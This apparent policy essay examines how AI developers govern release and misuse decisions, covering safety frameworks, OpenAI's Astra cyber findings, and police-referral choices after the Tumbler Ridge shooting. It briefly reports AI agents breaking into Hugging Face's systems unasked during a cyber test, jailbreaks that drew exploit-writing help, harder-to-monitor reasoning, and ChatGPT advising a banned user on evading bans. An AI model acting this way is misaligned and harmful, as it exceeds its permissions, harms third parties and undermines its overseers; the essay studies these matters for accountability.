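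Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, mostly because the reports and the roadmap reveal more about Anthropic's reasoning. They still object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. Among other things, they suggested requiring board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level, which they thought would be a relatively small burden. None of the four updates between April and July 2026 added such a requirement.

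One of those updates did strengthen the Trust. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, allowed it to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). The right to request a review matters because the policy makes one compulsory only when the report covers a model capable enough to transform AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required a review.

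Even then, the review normally comes too late to stop a decision, because the chief executive and the officer have already made it. Under the current policy, Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Their criticism could still embarrass the company into changing course or influence the next report. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

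Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must receive the full report. Previously, everyone with regular clearance got it unredacted. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason is that some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. That is plausible, and 200 people is still a large audience for an internal document. But some employees who might have noticed a mistake or misleading omission will no longer see the relevant passage.

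About once a year, an outside firm also reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. Anthropic conducted an earlier review itself and reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It considered the risk minimal in every case. The missing techniques seem more serious than the missed deadline, because they could make a model look safer than it is.

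### A committee with the power to approve

Google DeepMind seems to have chosen a third arrangement. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, released on 17 April 2026, added a section on governance. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body must review and approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

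The summary looks machine-written, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the release has to wait for the body's approval, a power that OpenAI expressly denies its Safety Advisory Group. The summary doesn't identify the body. The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* mentions two governance forums, Google DeepMind Launch Review and the AGI Futures Council. Launch Review sounds like the obvious candidate, but the name alone doesn't establish that.

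A committee that can refuse is stronger than one that can only advise, provided its members are willing to refuse. Their willingness depends on who they are, who appoints them and whether someone above them can overrule them. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

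### Complaints and disagreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a procedure for employees who think the company has broken its own rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation or raise concerns about how OpenAI implements the framework. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information.

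Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, staff could report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which was awkward when the complaint was about the officer. The current version lets employees choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The company also promises to protect employees from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to make informal inquiries, which may help someone who isn't sure that what they saw was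 a violation.

These procedures are less useful to someone who disagrees with a decision that broke no rule. For example, a tester might report that the filters against biological misuse are too weak, and the chief executive might read her report, find it too pessimistic and approve the release. At OpenAI she might try to frame her objection as a concern about implementation, but the framework gives neither her nor the advisory group a right to take the dispute to the board committee. The committee can demand the relevant papers, but only if it knows to ask for them.

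At Anthropic the tester has no appeal either, but any objection she wrote down during the internal review of a Risk Report should reach the board and the Trust, because the policy requires the company to send them the internal feedback along with the decision. This modest requirement is probably one of the most useful in any of these documents, because it lets an objection reach the directors without the tester having to accuse anyone of misconduct. It doesn't guarantee that the directors will read the objection or that the feedback they receive will be complete.

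The table compares the three documents that set out these roles in most detail.

| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | No team named | No team named | Internal specialists, unnamed |
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them | Safety Advisory Group and outside experts | Colleagues and, usually, outside experts |
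| Who decides on a release? | Chief executive or a designee | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop it? | Board, by reversing the decision | Nobody named | Board and Trust, when their approval is required |
| Who hears an appeal? | Nobody, though the board committee can review decisions | Nobody named | Nobody, though the board and Trust receive internal feedback |
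| Who hears a report of a violation? | Handled under a separate policy | Not covered | The officer, another executive or, if the officer is accused, a director |
| Who holds the named responsibilities? | A committee, the chief executive and the board | Two companies and the Irish company's board | The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust |

### Misuse that isn't catastrophic

These roles apply only to the risks each document covers, which exclude most of the misuse a large AI company deals with. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To be covered, a risk must also be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit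 these criteria. The company deals with political manipulation and influence operations through its usage rules, instructions for how models should behave, and misuse investigations.

The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, using roughly the same figures as SB 53, 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It does cover harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, so an operation that falls outside OpenAI's other framework can fall within this one. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release, so coverage doesn't yet mean a detailed test before launch.

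Anthropic's policy is narrower still. It defines catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to Anthropic's Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but weren't a formal category. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, includes cyberattacks and nuclear threats, but the Responsible Scaling Officer's powers come from the narrower policy, which doesn't list cyberattacks among its thresholds.

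In the hospital example, even seven attacks a year would probably do far less damage than OpenAI's definition of severe harm or Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe requires. The case would matter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only if it were a sign of something much larger, such as a model that could run whole attacks against well-defended networks. Fraud against individuals, sexual images of children, intimate images made without consent and a user's plan to kill one person are also too small in scale for these frameworks, however terrible they are for the victims.

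There is a reasonable argument for the high threshold: OpenAI wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and senior leaders who had to review every scam would have little time left for biological weapons. But smaller harms could still have a named decision-maker below the chief executive. A company could publish a short statement of which role may close an account, which may refer a user to the police, and who settles disputes between them.

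OpenAI lists possible safeguards for highly capable models, including human investigations, bans on users who break the rules, better channels to law enforcement, and target times for monitoring teams to detect and respond to misuse. A company needs the same tools to deal with ordinary crime, but OpenAI presents them as examples of how it might control a severe risk. It doesn't name the person who would decide to contact the police.

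## How misuse findings reach a release decision

The powers in a safety framework are of little use if the person who holds them never hears about a problem, or hears a milder version of it. A misuse finding usually goes through six steps: testers get a result, someone writes it up, advisers make a recommendation, an executive decides, engineers put any conditions in place, and someone checks that those conditions work. Information can go missing at every step, and the people who would notice are often absent.

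| Step | What can go missing | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | How hard the testers pushed the model, and flaws in the test itself | A second tester who reads the transcripts |
| Written assessment | Caveats, and disagreements among the testers | The testers, if they see the final text |
| Recommendation | The minority view | The adviser who lost the argument |
| Decision | The reasons, and the name of whoever decided | Directors, if they ask for the record |
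| Conditions on release | The link between a condition and the threat it should stop | The engineers who build the safeguard, if they know the threat |
| Check | Later changes that weaken a condition | Investigators, outside testers or, failing them, victims |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, offers an unusually detailed example, although nearly all the detail comes from OpenAI itself.

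### From test result to written finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and tests run over the previous few days. A model has Critical cyber capabilities if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only the goal.

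According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. It had begun applying stricter controls more than three weeks earlier, when it only suspected this. Had it waited for confirmation, it would have developed the model under the old rules during those weeks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, shows that the test results needed a good deal of interpretation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But it had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did well on that set too, and found two previously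 unknown flaws.

A biology test in the same report shows how easily a summary could reverse a finding. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of them, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct. The 90% is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. An executive who saw only the 63% would have concluded that the model knew less than the experts, when it may have declined to give answers it knew. The testers would spot that mistake immediately if someone showed them the summary.

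The cyber verdict also took judgement. OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while the previous model solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

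Someone who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's result, because the definition refers to "many hardened" systems. OpenAI chose the stricter reading and also published the awkward result. This is good practice because outsiders can see that the verdict was a judgement and where another assessor might disagree.

### Who recommended and who decided

OpenAI also wrote an internal Safeguards Report, and the system card includes a public summary that omits details that could help an attacker. According to OpenAI, the report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. OpenAI doesn't name the decision-maker there, but its Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, which suggests it was Sam Altman or someone he chose.

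Less is public about the decisions in August. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August and its longer one of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), both list "OpenAI" as the author. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the company had not said who decided to slow down.

Because of the anonymity, outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group wanted stricter conditions and lost, or proposed exactly what leadership approved. If Astra's safeguards turn out to be too weak, OpenAI's directors can presumably find out who argued for what, but regulators would have to ask, and customers and the public couldn't find out.

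On 1 September, while a new wave of red-teaming was still in progress, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. The formal decision may have come after those tests ended. Even so, a tester who found a serious problem on 2 September would have had to persuade the company to retract a statement it had just made publicly. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's training to refuse, and some of them got the model to help write exploits. The company added countermeasures, but the system card gives no dates for them.

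Caveats can also disappear when a long report is condensed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the system card to seven points. It keeps one unwelcome finding, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It omits the system card's warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had little time for its tests and couldn't finish those on how Astra's monitoring works when the model acts as an agent. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of what its alignment tests could not establish. Leadership may have known about these limits before the release, but readers of the first version got a shorter account of them.

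### What stopped in August

The pauses had two separate causes, the finding about Astra and an earlier security incident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, so this was not misuse, and Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

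The 7 August finding led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stronger security requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of those tasks were still paused. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the 7 August announcement one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security.

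A misuse finding only partly explains why the work stopped, because OpenAI was guarding against both malicious users and the model acting without permission. Isolated test environments mostly address the second danger, but some of the new controls address both. Stronger protection for Astra's weights, for example, makes it harder for criminals to steal a copy and run it without safeguards.

One OpenAI rule from August comes close to documented authority. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during internal work, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so nobody has to argue for a pause. But the duty falls on three teams rather than one person, so each could wait for another to act. OpenAI has not announced a similar default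 for releases that would hold back a model until any open objection was resolved.

### Conditions on release, and who checks them

The restrictions on customers address misuse much more directly. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

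For some tasks, vetted users can get far more help than ordinary users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need these exploits to check whether a flaw is real, but criminals who pose as a security firm, or steal the password of a genuine one, could get the same help. OpenAI still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help for vetted users, and even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. For the tasks that vetted access does open up, preventing misuse depends on how good the vetting is. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security, but the people who approve applications also need to know which threat they are guarding against,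 or they may see an application from a small, new security company only as a sale.

Conditions can also weaken after release. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which is reasonable, since defenders whose work keeps stopping may go elsewhere. But the company hears from angry customers and not from attackers the filters miss. Monitoring is also expensive, and OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Over a few months, small, sensible adjustments could undo much of what the advisory group approved. The announcement doesn't identify anyone who must approve a looser setting.

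Four private organisations tried to break Astra's safeguards before the launch, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Checks after the launch are less developed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, giving them access to some internal data, staff and systems. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this access falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They don't seem to cover whether the vetting for Daybreak Blue works.

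OpenAI has since made the earlier steps more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. Determinations from that review "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. If "may" means these steps are optional, some models could move forward without either body looking at them.

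The process can end with a developer deciding not to release a model. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the explanation that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

### Approvals at Meta and xAI

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children and, if a user asked for them, passages that demeaned people because of their race. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples involving children were mistaken and contrary to its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

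Only the passages about race concern misuse in the strict sense, because a child talking to a chatbot isn't trying to harm anyone. But the approvals are instructive in both cases. Astra's safeguards had a fairly clear chain of evidence and an anonymous decision-maker, whereas several departments approved Meta's standards and the reporting doesn't establish which of them was supposed to object. A lawyer may have checked whether the text was lawful and an engineer whether a model could follow it, each assuming that somebody else had checked whether it was acceptable, or someone may have objected and been overruled. Either way, Meta removed the passages only after a journalist asked about them, when the standards were already in force.

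There is even less of a record of how decisions were made in the Grok case. Around the start of 2026, people used the image tools of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, often in public replies on the social network X. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and later said that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Limiting the tools to subscribers may make offenders easier to identify, but the condition is unrelated to the threat, because a subscriber could still make the same image.

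CNN reported in January 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had pushed back against restrictions on Grok and that several safety staff had recently left. The report suggests that the pressure came from Musk, but it doesn't show who approved the tool, whether anyone had assessed this use before launch, or what the assessment said. The danger was already known, because abusers had been making such images with other software for years, so either nobody at xAI wrote the finding down or it didn't change the launch.

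### OpenAI's reorganisation

OpenAI changed who its own assessors reported to just before the Astra finding. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described a memo in which the company's chief research officer told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, on an interim basis. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

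Early reports differed on whether Heidecke had been replaced. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, described the new executive as Heidecke's replacement, whereas Stan reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor. Stan's account fits OpenAI's later description of Jain, whom a spokesperson called "our head of safety" in August.

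It is harder to establish whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that it did so at the end of July and gave responsibility for subjects such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web that the team still existed and had research leaders for cyber, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial on 18 August.

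Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team. That disagreement matters less for a misuse finding than whether someone below the chief executive sees all the subjects together and has time to examine them. OpenAI says that person is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems. Previously, it was the Head of Preparedness, who had no other job.

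OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post has had frequent turnover. Aleksander Madry, who led the team when it was announced in October 2023, moved to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI was advertising the post again in December 2025. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and held it for about five months before moving to work on self-improving AI systems. Other safety staff left that summer, including the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

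Turnover like this loses information that nobody thinks to write down. A new head can read the last Safeguards Report but may not know which tester tends to be cautious, which result the team argued about, or what the product team promised in exchange for an earlier release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still mentioned the post in May 2026, but two months later Scandinaro had left it, and The Next Web's account names no successor.

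### A central team or owners in the product teams

The best argument for a central team is independence. A cyber specialist who works every day with the people who built Astra has to tell colleagues, some of them friends, that their model must wait. A specialist in a separate team can say this more easily, and her promotion doesn't depend on the launch. Her independence is only partial, because she still works for the chief executive.

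A central team can also see connections that subject owners miss. OpenAI uses a common design for monitoring biological and cyber misuse, so a trick for getting round one monitor may well work on the other. Each subject owner might consider it a small problem in their own area, but someone who saw both reports would realise that the shared design was at fault. A central team can also apply the same standard of proof across subjects. As a precaution, OpenAI treated unclear biological results as High, and on 7 August it treated unclear cyber results just as cautiously. With separate owners, that consistency depends on whether they are equally cautious.

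The case for owners inside the research and product teams is that they know the work better and can act faster. It took specialists to see that the first browser Astra broke into lacked some protections. A generalist might have reported the break-in as conclusive, or thrown out the whole experiment when somebody pointed out the flaw. People close to the work also hear about a new feature before it appears in any plan, and can often fix a weakness themselves instead of sending a memo. The Next Web makes the related criticism that a central function can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

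The same article gives the opposing worry, that senior people in the teams that ship the product now make the decisions. OpenAI described a somewhat different structure, in which the subject leaders report to the head of safety. But safety as a whole now reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. The EU Code's presumed arrangement would keep the executive who monitors risk out of research and product development, so Glaese wouldn't fit that role. OpenAI could argue that the Safety Advisory Group provides the separate view, or that its structure satisfies the Code in some other way.

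Specialists embedded in the model team are probably better at running a test and explaining the result, while a separate team is probably better at challenging the recommendation and checking the release conditions months later, when the specialists have moved on to the next model. A sensible company would embed the testers and keep a small central group that sees every result, has no launch date to meet and can take a dispute outside the research organisation. This takes more work, because two groups have to understand the same evidence, and the central group will sometimes delay a model that was safe to release.

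The Astra case is a first, weak test of OpenAI's new structure. If the Financial Times had the timing right, senior staff had divided the work by subject about a week before the finding of 7 August, and the warning still reached leadership and the public within days. The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra also counts in the structure's favour. But the Hugging Face incident had just put the whole company on alert, and much of the testing must have been designed under the old arrangement. Besides, a pause is evidence only about warnings that reached leadership. If a subject leader quietly played down a finding, the public would not learn of it, at least until someone misused the model.

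The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it, but that would test the company's openness more than its internal communication. A company's own records would be better evidence. For each serious finding, an auditor could measure how many days it took to reach the person who decided, whether the testers' main caveats were still in the final memo, and how often an executive overruled the advice. The auditor could then compare the forecasts with the misuse that investigators found after release. The comparison would also have to count needless delays, because a structure that passes warnings on quickly but raises dozens of false ones may be no improvement.

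A company could compare a central panel with the subject owners by giving both the same test results, with a few flaws planted in them, and asking each for a recommendation without showing them the other's. It could then see who caught the flaws, how long they took, and whether the owners became more lenient when the file mentioned a launch date. This experiment would be more convincing than comparing OpenAI before and after July 2026, which wouldn't work because the company also changed its monitoring, its security and its standard of proof that summer.

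## How a misuse signal becomes a report to the authorities

Decisions about whether to report a customer to the police rarely leave a public record, unlike release decisions, which usually come with a system card or an announcement. Companies have good reasons to keep customers' conversations private, so outsiders tend to learn about a reporting decision only when it goes badly wrong. Most of the public evidence on how OpenAI makes these decisions comes from one such case, the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

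### From an automated flag to a referral

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the usual steps in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detects an account, and human reviewers then consider whether the user broke the usage rules and whether the company should tell the police.

A company can close an account within minutes and reopen it if the user turns out to have been writing fiction, but it can't take back a referral to the police, who then have the user's name and some very private conversations. OpenAI therefore sets a much higher threshold for a referral than for a ban. In the Tumbler Ridge case it looked for "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a spokeswoman quoted in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*.

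OpenAI has published more about how it responds when the police approach it than about how it decides to approach them. Its policy on government requests for user data, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires an officer who wants data in an emergency to describe the danger, explain why there is no time to get a warrant and show how the data would help (OpenAI, 2026). The policy doesn't list similar requirements for an OpenAI investigator who wants to approach the police, or specify who makes that decision and what the investigator can do if the request is refused.

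### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Financial Express summarised. Some thought she might be a real threat and wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so. The company's leaders decided against a referral, and OpenAI banned the account.

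The local police had already visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health, and at one point firearms had been temporarily removed from it. OpenAI presumably did not know this history, and the police were unaware of the conversations.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school before shooting herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

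OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Once her name became public, it discovered that she had been using a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. Global News also cited a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had given her advice, on the second account, about how to avoid another ban. The first ban had closed only the account OpenAI's reviewers knew about, and without a referral, nobody outside the company had a reason to look for another.

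Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that in June 2025 the company had not found "credible and imminent planning". It had since made its criteria more flexible, she wrote, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a date, and specialists in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated filters' settings.

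According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun refining the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the attack. If so, OpenAI may have had both a looser reporting threshold and a closed file that met it before the attack. The letter contains no mention of a review of old files. A company that loosens its threshold could recheck its recent bans with fairly little effort, since someone has already read the conversations and identified the worst ones.

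Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "grossly insufficient" (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in California that month. Their lawyers said the families chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported that pupils and staff who had been at the school filed more lawsuits in September.

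The province also sued that month. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province accuses the company of negligence, selling a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. It says one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. That may be true, but the earlier visits and the removal of the firearms hadn't prevented it, and nobody can know what the police would have done with a report in June 2025.

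OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas*, 2026). California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI's lawyers say neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. They also say that the US Constitution protects the conversations as free speech, and that the user never mentioned the school in more than 10,000 messages. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments.

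On 3 December, the judge rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the full complaints were due to enter the public record on 8 December, with instructions for making weapons and one person's name removed. The conversations should help outsiders judge what the reviewers saw. The plaintiffs have also requested OpenAI's internal documents on the decision, which they need in order to find out what the reviewers told the leaders.

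### A meeting about ten cases

OpenAI's staff were already arguing about police referrals in general in the summer of 2025. Mint's summary of a second Wall Street Journal report, which relied on unnamed sources, describes a meeting where investigators and staff from operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to work out when the company should contact the police. OpenAI was typically making 15 to 30 referrals a year, and the investigators wanted far more.

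The legal team argued for giving users more privacy, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed inside the company. OpenAI said it was concerned that too many referrals would cause harm, such as distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

One of the cases involved a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help, and OpenAI referred him to the authorities. Staff also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school, in which ChatGPT took part, and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities about him, and the employees who spoke to the newspaper knew of no violence by him since.

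It is hard to see what rule separates these two cases. The Texas teenager had identified a place and apparently had a weapon, so the only visible differences are the timing and the fact that he called it a fantasy. Perhaps the full conversations explain the different outcomes. If they don't, the outcome may have depended on who made the decision.

The Texas teenager has apparently not hurt anyone, but that doesn't show the leaders were right, and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge doesn't show that the investigators were right about all ten cases. Most people who fantasise about violence never commit any, so a company could ignore nearly every warning and be right most of the time. The press is also far more likely to hear about a missed attacker than about a family frightened by a report on a son who had only been writing a story.

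The meeting brought together people who knew different things, which many companies fail to do. But the published account doesn't mention a written rule that came out of the meeting, or anyone with the job of settling the dispute between the investigators and the lawyers.

### Unheard, overruled or below the threshold

According to the first account of the Tumbler Ridge case, a dozen people discussed the warning, some of them argued for calling the police, and leaders made a decision. If so, the warning did reach people who could act on it, and theories about why people in groups stay silent explain little about the missing referral. The leaders may still have heard a milder version than the reviewers wrote, and the internal documents could show whether they did.

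The explanation fits the second account much better, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected that account to the banned user until after the attack. Detection failed there, and better communication between the teams would have helped only if the investigators had told the people who run the detection system which banned users worried them most. O'Leary's promise to give priority to "the highest risk offenders" suggests that this communication was weak.

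Another explanation is that leaders heard the warning and overruled it. The Wall Street Journal's account supports this, but sources differ on how many people they overruled. The mother of a wounded 12-year-old wrote that 12 employees had wanted to contact the authorities, CityNews reported. According to the Journal, about a dozen employees took part and only some of them wanted this. In Infobae's summary of the later court filings, the plaintiffs refer to two reviewers who found the threat credible and recommended contacting the police. The leaders may have sided with the majority if only two of the 12 wanted a referral, but if all 12 did, the leaders rejected the judgement of everyone who had read the messages.

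Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, had blocked the recommendations. OpenAI denies this, and no court has tested the claim. A team that looks after the company's reputation has a conflict of interest in such a decision, since a referral might reveal to the public that employees read some users' conversations.

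The remaining explanation is that everyone applied the threshold correctly and the threshold was wrong. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's statement that its newer criteria would have led to a referral, though OpenAI said this under heavy political pressure two weeks after the attack, when it was easy to see which account deserved one. The timing of the attack is a simpler reason to doubt the old threshold. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who concluded in June 2025 that violence was not imminent would have been right, and the rule would still have failed. Any test that requires imminence will tend to miss people who prepare slowly, and it will miss more of them if the company bans them early and then loses sight of them.

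The last two explanations probably both apply. The leaders overruled some of their staff, and could defend doing so by pointing to the word "imminent". The result might have been different if the threshold had been lower, or if someone else had applied it, since "credible" leaves plenty of room for judgement. Telling the two explanations apart would require a record from June 2025 of each part of the test, the evidence on it and the reason for the answer, and it isn't clear that OpenAI kept one.

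### The price of a looser threshold

OpenAI could refer more people to the authorities, but this would have a downside, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 flagged accounts, 5 of which belong to people planning attacks. The company can use a strict test, which requires a target, a means and a time, or a loose one, which requires only a serious cause for concern.

| Result (all figures invented) | Strict test | Loose test |
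|---|---|---|
| Planners referred | 2 | 4 |
| Planners missed | 3 | 1 |
| Other people wrongly referred | 20 | 200 |
| Referrals for each planner found | 11 | 51 |

The loose test finds two more planners and wrongly refers 180 more people:

(200 − 20) ÷ (4 − 2) = 90 wrongful referrals for each further planner found

The loose test correctly clears 795 of the 995 harmless users, or about 80%. But harmless users outnumber planners by 199 to 1, so even a fairly accurate test refers far more harmless users than planners.

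The police may hear about a planner and still fail to prevent the attack. If they stopped one in three (another invented figure), there would be 270 wrongful referrals for each attack prevented. They would also have to handle 204 reports instead of 22, so they might give each one less attention and stop a smaller share of planners.

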